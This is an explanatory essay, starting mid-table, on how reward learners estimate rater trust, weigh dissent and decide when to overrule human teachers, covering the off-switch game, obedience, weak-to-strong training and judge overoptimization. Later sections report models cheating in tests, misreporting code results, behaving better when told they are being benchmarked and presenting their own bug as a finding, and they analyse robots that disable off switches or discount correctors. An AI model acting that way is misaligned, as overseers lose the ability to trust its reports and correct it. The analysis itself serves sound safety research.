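| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 12% | −0.12 | 0.88 |

Reducing a rater's α from 1 to 0.25 cuts the influence of a choice that contradicts the model by more than four fifths, but cuts the influence of an expected choice by only about a fifth. This is because the model's scores are probably wrong when a trusted rater contradicts them, whereas a contradiction from an unreliable rater is not very surprising. A vote for B from a rater with α = −1 has the same effect as a trusted rater's vote for A.

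The learner can't determine α from one rater's choices, because the formula contains only the product of α and the reward gap. Someone who picks A 88% of the time might have α = 1 and a gap of 2, or α = 0.25 and a gap of 8. If a second rater compares the same two attempts and picks A only 62% of the time, the learner can at least infer that the second rater's α is a quarter of the first's.

### Learning trust and reward together

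*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) presents TriTrust-PBRL (preference-based reinforcement learning), which learns the reward and every rater's α at the same time. Earlier methods for ranking a fixed list of items also allowed negative coefficients, but in TriTrust the scores train a robot, so an error in them also changes which attempts the raters see next.

The gradient for a rater's trust is

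$$[\,\sigma(\alpha_k\,\Delta R) - y\,]\;\Delta R$$

Suppose the model scores A 2 points higher than B and a rater's α is 0.5, so the model gives a 73% probability that the rater picks A. Each vote for A then gives a gradient of −0.54, which raises α, and each vote for B gives 1.46, which lowers it. If the rater picks A 73% of the time, the gradients average to zero and α stays about the same. If the rater picks at random, the average is 0.46 and α falls towards zero. If the rater nearly always picks B, α falls below zero.

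To stop a few raters' values from growing without limit, TriTrust squeezes each α into the range from −1 to 1, then divides it by the largest absolute value among the raters. If four raters have squeezed values of 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.8, their trust becomes 1, 1, 0.25 and −1. TriTrust then multiplies each rater's influence on the reward by a further weight proportional to the absolute value of their trust. For the same prediction error, the third rater has a sixteenth of the first rater's influence instead of a quarter, and the fourth has as much influence as the first but in the opposite direction.

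### Two answers that fit equally well

Suppose three raters usually prefer A and a fourth usually prefers B. The model can fit these choices with a reward gap of 2 in favour of A, trust of 1 for the first three raters and −1 for the fourth. It can fit them equally well with a gap of 2 in favour of B, trust of −1 for the first three and 1 for the fourth. The product of trust α and reward gap ΔR is the same for each rater in both cases, so the predicted choices are the same, but a robot trained on the second reward would learn to do the opposite of what it should. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity between a person who pursues a goal well and one who pursues its opposite badly.

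Hosseini and colleagues prove that if the raters' comparisons overlap enough, this reversal is the only ambiguity that affects behaviour. More data can't resolve it, so the outcome depends on how training starts.

TriTrust starts by giving every attempt a reward of zero and every rater a trust of 1. Each vote pushes the gap between two attempts' rewards by 0.5, so if three raters prefer attempt A and one prefers attempt B, the net push is 1 towards A. Trust doesn't change yet, because its gradient is multiplied by the gap, which is still zero. Once A is ahead, the three raters who prefer it gain trust and the fourth loses it, which moves A further ahead.

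A reward model with large random starting scores can go wrong before the votes have much effect. Suppose it starts by scoring B above A by 1.4. The three raters who prefer A then seem to be wrong, so the model trusts them less. Because their underlying α values start at only 0.01, they soon turn negative, and the model then counts each of these raters' votes for A as a vote for B.

### What the majority decides

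Hosseini and colleagues tested both starting points with simulated raters. Each rater judged 256 pairs of attempts that no other rater saw. Reliable raters tended to pick the better attempt and adversarial raters the worse, while random raters guessed. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction over 200 runs with different random seeds.

| Raters | Zero start | Large random start |
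|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

If a large random start picked a direction by chance, it should be right about half the time, so 18% is surprisingly low. This may be partly because a run counted as correct only if the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one. Ordinary random starting values are much smaller than the ones in this test. With an average starting gap of 0.5, roughly what a standard network would have, the success rate was at least 92% whenever most raters were reliable.

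The researchers then tried all 66 possible mixtures of ten reliable, adversarial and random raters. With a zero start, the reward was correct about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones and about half the time when the numbers were equal. It was reversed when adversarial raters outnumbered reliable ones. Random raters made little difference, except that a large number of them made the results less clear when the other two groups were nearly equal.

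With three reliable raters and one adversarial rater, trust values averaged 0.84 for the reliable raters and −0.84 for the adversary. With three adversaries and one reliable rater, the adversaries got positive trust and the reliable rater got negative trust. In both cases, the learner's data come from three raters who agree and one who doesn't. A trust value learned this way therefore measures agreement with the majority that forms early in training. It is evidence of reliability only if there is another reason to believe the majority is right.

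A few comparisons with known answers could provide such a reason. Even one could determine the direction if it is certain to be correct. An expert's five checks similarly determined which labels were good in LEOS-IL. Hosseini and colleagues leave external anchors of this kind to future work.

TriTrust also learns negative trust only when an adversary reverses its answers consistently. When the adversary was only a quarter or half as decisive, TriTrust still reversed its votes but gave them less weight. When the adversary switched at random between honest and reversed answers, trust ended up near zero or slightly positive, so TriTrust mostly ignored those votes.

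### Robots with one bad rater

Hosseini and colleagues also added TriTrust to PEBBLE, an existing method that trains robots from comparisons and treats all raters alike. In simulation, with three reliable raters and one adversarial rater, a robot arm trained with TriTrust swept an object into a hole about 85% of the time, compared with 100% when it learned from the true reward. PEBBLE alone stayed near zero, and RIME, a method that filters out suspicious comparisons, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust. In a running task, TriTrust scored about 800 and the best alternative scored 570.

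RIME looks for individual bad labels and was not meant for a rater who is always wrong, so this comparison favours TriTrust. The differences were smaller when the fourth rater only guessed.

A consistent adversary can be more useful than a random rater. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, two reliable raters and three random ones produced a score of 263. Replacing one random rater with an adversary raised the score to 533, because TriTrust could reverse the adversary's votes and learn from them. This advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

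No two raters judged the same pair in these experiments, so the proof about overlapping comparisons doesn't apply. Raters were linked only through the shared reward network, where learning from one rater's comparisons also changes the scores of attempts that others judged. All the raters were simulated, and in the tests that worked well, reliable raters were in the majority or at least outnumbered the adversaries.

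### Expertise in crowds of labellers

*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to people who label text for a language model. It uses ILEED's skill formula, in which a person either follows the best policy or chooses at random, but replaces the best policy with the language model's prediction. Training adjusts the language model and the estimate of each rater's expertise together, without using any known correct answers.

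In one test, Ghiasvand and colleagues used crowd workers' judgments of whether comments on Wikipedia discussion pages were personal attacks. They trained on labels from the 150 workers who agreed least with the reference answers and the 150 who agreed most. With one label per comment, REALM reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. With all the labels, REALM reached 93.5%, compared with 84.9% for majority voting and 91.6% for the older Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each worker's error rates before training begins.

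REALM can improve results more when the best and worst workers are mixed than it could with an ordinary crowd. On a dataset of emotions labelled by trained raters of similar quality, it made almost no difference.

REALM ranked simulated raters correctly in all 15 test cases. On tasks with three to five options, it estimated the expertise of raters who were right 90% of the time at 0.81 to 0.99. On PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics, its estimate for such a rater was only 0.28 when the other two raters were bad. Guessing is harder to distinguish from knowledge when there are only two options, because a guess is right half the time. Preference comparisons usually have two options as well, so expertise estimates from them may be just as unreliable.

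Like ILEED, REALM can't represent a rater who does worse than chance. Someone who is right only 10% of the time on two-option questions is reliably wrong, and TriTrust would reverse their answers. In the PIQA test, two of the three raters were like this, so most of the labels were wrong. Ordinary training lowered the largest model's accuracy to 26%, below the 50% expected from guessing, yet REALM reached 76%.

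TriTrust's results suggest that a learner with no prior knowledge would have trusted the two bad raters over the good one. REALM probably avoided this because the language model could already answer many of the questions correctly before this training began, which made the good rater look reliable. Prior knowledge can therefore replace trusted examples, but it helps least on questions about which the model has learned nothing.

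### Rewarding consensus

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, work directly with preferences. Their method, RGPO, estimates how often each rater would choose the first answer, the second answer or a tie, depending on which of the three is correct. The correct choice is unknown, so RGPO alternates between estimating it from the raters' votes and updating its estimates of the raters. A rater's reliability is their average chance of choosing correctly.

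RGPO then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. If a share p of the reliability-weighted votes goes to one answer, leaving out ties, the weight is

$$\tilde s = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh\left(\frac{1-H}{\lambda}\right)+1\right], \qquad H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With λ = 1, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88. A three-to-two split among equally reliable raters gets 0.51, so it still counts more than half as much as a unanimous vote.

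Removing comparisons has a stronger effect on the contested ones. RGPO drops any comparison it classes as a tie. Simple averaging of the votes classed about 12% of comparisons as ties in each of two datasets, while RGPO classed 29% and 32%.

Huang and colleagues added RGPO to three standard training methods and tested it on two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It improved 32 of 36 benchmark scores, though often only slightly. Gains were typically small with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on a set of hard prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Dropping the comparisons that raters had said they were least confident about instead raised it to 45.2%, about half the gain.

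RGPO needs data that shows which judgements came from the same person. One dataset identified its 227 raters, but a handful had made so few judgements that their reliability scores were unstable and very low. The other did not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated all judgements in the same position in the list as one person's. If those judgements came from several people, the score is an average over them. RGPO still improved most results on this dataset, but some of that gain may have come from removing contested comparisons, which doesn't require knowing who the raters are.

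### Reliability that depends on the question

TriTrust and RGPO give each rater a single reliability score for all comparisons. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) argue that a judgement's reliability depends on both the rater and the attempts they compare. They replace the fixed coefficient with a function, β(A, B), that can be high for some comparisons and low for others. *Modeling Annotator Expertise* had already described annotators with knowledge of different parts of the data, but only for ordinary labelling tasks.

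Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four raters who were each reliable about a different range of robot behaviour. A walking robot's average score was 259 when PEBBLE sent every comparison to a random rater, and 890 when PEBBLE sent each one to the rater with the most expertise on it. In a pole-balancing task, the same change raised the score from 396 to 756, although results varied a lot between the five runs.

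Some comparisons had no good rater because the two attempts fell into different raters' areas of expertise. Choosing pairs of similar attempts avoided this and raised the walking score to 950, but it lowered the balancing score to 580. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest that comparing similar attempts may have given the learner too little information.

In these experiments the learner knew each rater's expertise, which it wouldn't know with real people. Later work tries to estimate it. According to Hosseini and colleagues, *Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise* (Czempin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns the reward together with a coefficient for each rater, which can vary with the situation. The method assumes that no rater is adversarial, so the coefficients can't be negative. It uses a small set of trusted comparisons to choose which version of the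 trained model to keep.

One version of REALM estimates each rater's expertise separately for each task. In a test with three sets of questions, it reached 61.4% accuracy when only one simulated rater was reliable on each task, compared with 54.9% for ordinary training. The model was given the set each question came from. Real conversations don't have such clear topics, so a learner would also have to find the groups of questions on which a rater's reliability stays the same.

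Another approach is to choose when to ask for feedback and whom to ask. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) presents algorithms that do this. They did better than simpler alternatives in tests on recommending papers and on COVID-19 vaccine testing.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Even with a separate score for each topic, a learner may be wrong to assume that a rater has a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two datasets for cases where the same person had rated similar material more than once on a scale from 0 to 100. In one of them, PRISM, people scored answers from language models, and one person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

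In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The kind of inconsistency depended on the content. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone gave conflicting scores to identical exchanges in PRISM. They judged that in 25, such as the greeting, people had no real basis for a preference. In 14 others, people seemed to be weighing different considerations each time. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

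The researchers also tried to predict which people would be inconsistent. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables explained almost none of the differences, so developers probably can't screen out inconsistent raters in advance. Raters may still differ, but a learner would have to discover this from their answers.

A single trust value for each rater doesn't separate questions where the rater has a firm view from those where the rater is guessing. Suppose the reward gap is always 2, and on half the comparisons a rater has α = 1 and picks the better answer 88% of the time. On the other half, the rater guesses. The overall rate is 69%, which corresponds to α = 0.4. A choice that contradicts the model then has a gradient of 0.28 on every comparison, when it should have 0.88 on the first half and zero on the second.

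*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model according to how well a rater's feedback is likely to match their real preferences. The reward model could then give less weight to a rater's judgement on a confusing question without discounting their other judgements.

Discarding inconsistent raters altogether can change what the model learns to value. In PluriHarms, people who were more consistent than average rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did. Part of this gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. They did not test whether this would produce a better reward model.

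Raters can each be consistent and still understand a question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If most raters share the first reading, a method based on agreement will treat the second rater as unreliable.

### What happens to dissent

Suppose eight people prefer short answers and two prefer detailed ones, and each picks their favourite 88% of the time. With equal trust, the reward model gives short answers an advantage of about 1. TriTrust would give the two dissenters a trust of −1, which raises the advantage to 2. A detailed answer that is better by 1.5 in some other respect, such as accuracy, would then score lower than a short one, although it would score higher under equal trust. Setting the dissenters' trust to zero would also produce an advantage of 2, but with a trust of −1, each of their votes for a detailed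 answer pushes the model towards short ones.

The two dissenters haven't made a mistake. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) warns that combining everyone's feedback into one reward model can suppress minority preferences, and learned trust can make this worse. A reward model given only comparisons can't distinguish a rater who wants something different from one who has misread the instructions and keeps choosing the worse answer. Reversing the second rater's votes is reasonable, but whether developers may rightly discount either rater is a separate question.

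A minority can also be right about a matter of fact. Suppose five people compare finished runs of a robot sorting objects into boxes, and the reward model is given each object's colour and weight. All five prefer runs in which the robot grasps objects cleanly. Four judge the boxes by colour, while the fifth knows that the right box depends on weight. If colour and weight are unrelated, the fifth person's choices about boxes look random to a model that has learned to reward matching colours. The model's trust in that person about boxes therefore falls towards zero, even though they are the only one who knows the rule.

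Estimating trust separately for each topic can make this problem worse. If each person had one score for everything, the fifth person would keep some influence over the boxes by agreeing with the others about grasping, but a separate score for boxes would remove that influence. State-dependent trust helped the sorting robot because the robot could compare advice with real rewards. When agreement is the only evidence, separate scores give the majority on each topic more power. The learner would need some trusted comparisons about boxes, not just about grasping.

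RGPO can lose rare knowledge in a different way. If one specialist disagrees with four other raters, RGPO gives the comparison less weight than a unanimous one, even if it has correctly identified the specialist as the most reliable rater. If RGPO classifies the comparison as a tie, it removes the specialist's judgement from training.

Some researchers avoid forcing everyone into one reward. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) gives the reward model a second input, z, that represents what is distinctive about a rater:

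$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid z) = \sigma\big(r(A,z) - r(B,z)\big)$$

A separate network estimates z from a set of the rater's comparisons. Raters who like detailed answers can then get a different z from raters who like short ones, so the model doesn't have to treat either group as unreliable.

Blair and colleagues (2025) build a separate reward model for each person from a conversation in which a language model helps them criticize an agent's behaviour and reflect on what they want. In studies with 30 participants, adding this reflection improved the reward models' accuracy by 9–12%.

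Learning a separate reward for each rater can preserve mistakes as well as differences in taste. A model that learned a personal reward for each person who sorted objects by colour would record a preference for putting blue objects in the blue box. Most of those people would presumably drop that preference if someone told them that the boxes were for heavy and light objects.

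## When should a learner overrule the people who teach it?

A learner that gives someone's judgement little weight partly overrules that person. This makes sense if the judgement is probably wrong, but people sometimes have a right to decide even then.

### What the judgement is for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles raters can play when a developer trains a language model on their preferences. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to look at. They can supply evidence about a fact. Or they can, as a representative sample of the public, have the authority to decide.

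Suppose a company wants its chatbot to sound neutral and a rater keeps choosing the excited answers. The rater's job is only to apply the company's taste, so the company can ignore those choices without asking whether excitement is better. OpenAI worked largely this way on InstructGPT, a 2022 language model. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own answers as a soft minimum when choosing raters.

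Medication doses are different because the right dose doesn't depend on what the company or the raters think. A trust weight fits this case best. If a pharmacist is right about doses 95% of the time and another rater is right half the time, weighting them equally makes the chatbot less accurate. Giving the second rater less weight wrongs nobody, because their judgement was useful only as evidence.

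Coyne's example of a question of authority is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne argues that the public should decide whether the chatbot takes a stance. Suppose 60 people in a representative sample of 100 want it to answer and 40 want it to decline. A method that learns how much to trust people from how often they agree with others would discount the 40 votes, or even reverse them. The majority would have won anyway, but the 40 had a reason to accept the result only because their votes counted equally, and the method takes that reason away.

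Coyne thinks this authority belongs to a group that represents the population, not to a single rater, and that the developer has to agree to be bound by the group. Coyne also warns that if developers screen out raters who disagree with them, they should not claim that independent raters decided the question. That claim makes the raters look partly responsible for answers that the developer chose.

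Vague instructions can also leave raters unsure which role they are meant to play. A rater asked to pick the more "helpful" answer may not know whether to apply company policy, their own view or the community's standards. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why raters often disagree, and proposes collecting judgements about tone, facts and political questions separately, with different raters and rules for each. This costs more, and someone still has to decide what to do when the results conflict.

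### When waiting for permission pays

Even when a person's judgement counts only as evidence, a learner can have good reason to let that person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what is good for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to either allow the plan or switch the robot off.

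Suppose the sorting robot believes with probability q that its plan puts an object in the right box, for a reward of 10. Otherwise the reward is −10. Switching off earns 0. The person makes the wrong call with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. The expected rewards are

$$\text{act} = 10\,(2q-1), \qquad \text{wait} = 10\,(q-e)$$

| Robot's confidence in its plan | Act at once | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time | Wait for a person who errs 30% of the time |
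|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | 6.5 |

Waiting for a person is better than acting when e, the person's chance of being wrong, is less than 1 − q, the robot's chance of being wrong. A robot that is 80% sure should therefore wait only for someone who is wrong less than 20% of the time. A robot that is completely certain should never wait for anyone who makes mistakes.

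Higher stakes can change this. If choosing the wrong box loses 100 instead of 10, a robot that is 95% sure can expect to gain 4.5 by acting and about 8 by waiting for the person, who errs 10% of the time. The robot should wait even though it is right more often than the person, because the person catches most of the mistakes that would lose 100.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They allow a plan of value U with probability

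$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

Here a larger β means more mistakes, the opposite of the rationality coefficient in preference models. With β = 5, the person stops a plan worth −10 about 88% of the time, but stops one worth −1 only 55% of the time. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

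$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's decision depends on the plan's value. In the second term, Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrides the robot's best guess. Suppose μ and β are both 5, so that the person and the plan's expected value stay the same while the standard deviation changes. With a standard deviation of 10, Δ is about 2.8 − 1.8, or 1.0, so the robot should wait. With a standard deviation of 2, Δ is about 0.2 − 1.4, or −1.2, so the robot should go ahead.

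Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. This seems right, but by the same calculation, a robot should bypass an adult whenever it is sure enough, even though it could be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version of the problem where the person first communicates a preference. If the person isn't fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

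In the game, the person serves only as a source of evidence, so the case for deferring to them weakens as the robot learns. An owner's right to stop a machine doesn't weaken as the machine learns, because it doesn't depend on knowing more than the machine does. The game also gives the robot no other source of evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source might disable its switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

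### Doing better than following orders

A robot that receives many orders can use them to work out what the person giving them wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that obeys every order with one that infers the person's values from all the orders so far and does whatever best serves them.

Suppose a person wants heavy objects in the right-hand box and light ones in the left-hand box, but gives the wrong order one time in five. A robot that always obeys puts 80% of the objects in the correct box and gets an average reward of 6 per object. A robot that eventually works out the rule then gets 10 per object, because it disobeys the mistaken orders.

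Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that the two do equally well only if the person never errs. The proof covers a series of decisions in which one choice doesn't affect the next. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants.

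The robot doesn't need to know exactly how error-prone the person is. Suppose it picks the values that make the person's orders so far most probable. If it assumes the person makes more mistakes than they do, its estimated values all change by the same factor, which leaves its choices unchanged.

A wrong idea of what the person might care about does much more harm. Suppose the person wants fragile heavy objects in the left-hand box, a quarter of the heavy objects are fragile, and the robot can't sense fragility. The person now slips only 5% of the time, so an obedient robot would earn 9 per heavy object. The inferring robot is told "right" for 72.5% of heavy objects, concludes that all heavy objects belong in the right-hand box, and earns only 5. It also concludes that the person is wrong about heavy objects 27.5% of the time, because it mistakes every correct order about a fragile one for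 a slip.

In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots that lacked relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the always-obedient ones. It is therefore safer for a robot to consider too many possible reasons for an order than too few.

Milli and colleagues also propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys a first batch of orders, ten in the simulations. For each order, it finds the values that best explain that order alone, then checks whether it would have chosen the same action with those values. If the robot's model includes all the relevant features, the actions should nearly always match. If many orders can't be explained by any values, the model is probably missing something and the robot should go on obeying. This check improved results when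 features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

It wouldn't catch the missing fragility, though, because an order to put one heavy object in either box makes sense by itself. The conflict appears only when the robot compares several orders, and even then it looks like human error.

### A student that backs its own answers

The same problem arises when a language model can answer more accurately than whoever labels its training data. Researchers study it by training a strong model on the answers of a weaker one, which stands in for a human supervisor. In 2023, Burns and colleagues found that the strong student can outperform its weak supervisor, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalization. They measured how much the student closes the gap between the supervisor's score and the score the student would have reached with correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student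 scores 75%, and it would have scored 90% with correct labels, it has closed half the gap.

Burns and colleagues also proposed a confidence loss, which lets the student favour its own answer over the supervisor's label. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes its parts. For a yes-or-no question, the loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

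CE is cross-entropy, a penalty for differing from a target. f is the student's probability for "yes", f_w is the supervisor's, and f̂ is f rounded to 0 or 1. Together, the two penalties push the student's probability towards a single target, (1 − α)f_w + αf̂.

Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the supervisor gives it 0.1. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.55, so the student's probability falls but its answer stays "yes". With α = 0.25, the target is 0.33, and the student's answer changes to "no". With α = 0, the target is 0.1, the same as in ordinary training on the supervisor's labels.

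The loss reinforces the student's mistakes as strongly as its correct answers. If "yes" is correct but the student gives it 0.3 and the supervisor 0.4, the target with α = 0.5 is 0.2, and the student becomes more confident in the wrong answer than either of them was. The formula also doesn't account for how much the student knows about the question, which a training count would at least roughly indicate.

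*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) supports the idea that a student's confidence can be useful. It finds that students outperform their supervisors by more when the students' predictions are more decisive.

Whether a learner corrects its teacher's mistakes can also depend on how long it trains. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed a small neural network that learns from a simpler one. With plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training goes on too long, possibly because it learns the general pattern first and the simpler network's mistakes later. With little data, fitting the labels may be harmless or harmful, depending on how much data the student has.

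The supervisor's confidence is a further risk. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can completely destabilize a student when it encounters data unlike what the supervisor knew. The paper treats the problem as learning which labels to trust, much as the sorting robot has to learn when to believe advice about boxes.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically that the value of a supervisor's labels depends on the part of the supervisor's error that the student can learn, rather than on the supervisor's overall accuracy. Suppose one supervisor gets 20% of questions wrong at random and another gets 10% wrong because it always misreads the word "not". The student may average out the random mistakes but learn the misreading, and would then do better with the less accurate supervisor. A method that weights supervisors by their own errors can be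 arbitrarily far from the best choice for the student.

### Better than the answer key

Current models are sometimes right when experts are wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer that the researchers could check. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them when it could search the web. Several of those 49 answers seemed wrong at first, but the experts rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors, and Astra's answers were correct. If a developer had used the original solutions to assign rewards in training, Astra would have lost reward for those correct answers.

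*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found many more errors of this kind. It audited 98 rejected questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test written by experts. It traced 86 to errors in the test, four to the grader and eight to the model. In a separate set of 50 expert-written questions on condensed matter, it found errors in 30.

These results don't mean that a model should trust itself whenever it disagrees with an expert. Without web search, Astra wrongly rejected two of the TheoPhysEval problems as impossible. Chandra and colleagues also rechecked solutions because Astra had disagreed with them, so they could have missed a mistake that Astra shared with an expert.

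Models look less trustworthy on open-ended work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set the models' text limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

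Models that judge written work can also favour their own. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models were no less biased towards their own output and were sometimes more so. But Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that models judging stories favoured those from their own model family only slightly.

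Someone could redo the calculations in the physics problems, so nobody had to decide whether to trust Astra or the expert. Astra's disagreement was useful because it helped the experts see where to look. Most office work can't be checked this way. When a model rates its own report above a person's, there is often no calculation to redo, and the model's judgement is what is in doubt.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

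Trusting a judge too much does more harm when a learner trains to get high scores from that judge. Suppose a judge scores 99% of a model's answers correctly, but the other 1% are bad answers that get the top score. If the model submits one answer at random, it has a 1% chance of being one of the bad ones. If the model writes 10 answers and submits the one with the highest score, the chance is about 10%. With 100 answers it is 63%, and with 500 it is 99%.

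The judge is as accurate as before, but the search is more likely to pick an answer that fools it. A more accurate judge delays this problem without preventing it. If only one answer in 1,000 fools the judge, a search through 1,000 answers still has a 63% chance of including one that does. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect without generating hundreds of answers to each question, because it makes the kinds of answer that score well more common. A trust weight that a developer estimated before training can therefore be much too high by the end.

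peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives a recent example of a model exploiting weak judges. The tests put models in situations where they could cheat by taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs overall, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. When peralice skimmed the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations made it seem that the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. A person had nearly overruled a correct grader because the model's account was persuasive.

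In one test, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when told in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Telling the earlier Fable 5.1 the same thing made little difference (57% and 53%). A developer who judges a model by its behaviour in obvious tests may therefore trust it too much elsewhere. The experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. Because the experiments used finished models, they also can't show whether training against weak graders caused the cheating.

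### When the learner blames the teacher

A learner can also resist correction by deciding that the people who correct it are unreliable. Suppose a robot sorts objects into two boxes and treats its own choices as the truth when it estimates how often a person is wrong. The person is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the robot's. The less accurate the robot is, the less it will trust the person, even though it needs their help more. If the robot is also right 90% of the time, they disagree about 18% of objects, so it puts the person's error rate at 18% instead of 10%. If the robot is right only 60% of the time, they disagree about 42% of objects, and it puts the person's error rate at 42%.

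Each correction then further lowers the robot's trust in its teachers. The robot may also overrate its own accuracy, and under the rule from the off-switch game, it would then stop waiting for permission. It needs outside evidence, such as a reward or a few trusted answers.

Designers can make the robot less certain of its goals, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding more uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, since a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it is inefficient.

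Milli and colleagues' first safeguard is to have the robot obey every order at the start. This includes mistaken orders, and some of those mistakes may be irreversible. Giving the robot more features to consider makes it more obedient, but it must then learn more from the same number of orders.

Another option is to keep interruptions from distorting what the robot learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe work by Orseau and Armstrong, who treat an interruption as a forced change in the robot's behaviour. If there are limits on how often interruptions happen, some learning methods can still find the best policy for the reward they were given, as they would without interruptions. But if that reward is wrong, the robot will go on learning to do what people keep stopping.

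Designers can also give certain people the authority to stop the robot, regardless of how much it has learned to trust their advice. This means accepting some mistaken stops. If a good plan earns 10 and a bad one loses 10, a robot that is rightly 95% sure of its plans loses an average of 0.5 per object by waiting for a decision from someone who errs 10% of the time. If only 70% of its plans are actually good, waiting gains an average of 2 per object. A designer who thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the robot is this overconfident should make it wait, even though the robot calculates that it would do better by acting immediately.

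The designer still has to choose who holds that authority. Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. The car therefore needs some way to distinguish the owner from the child, and it shouldn't be able to classify the owner as a child because the owner keeps disagreeing with its driving.
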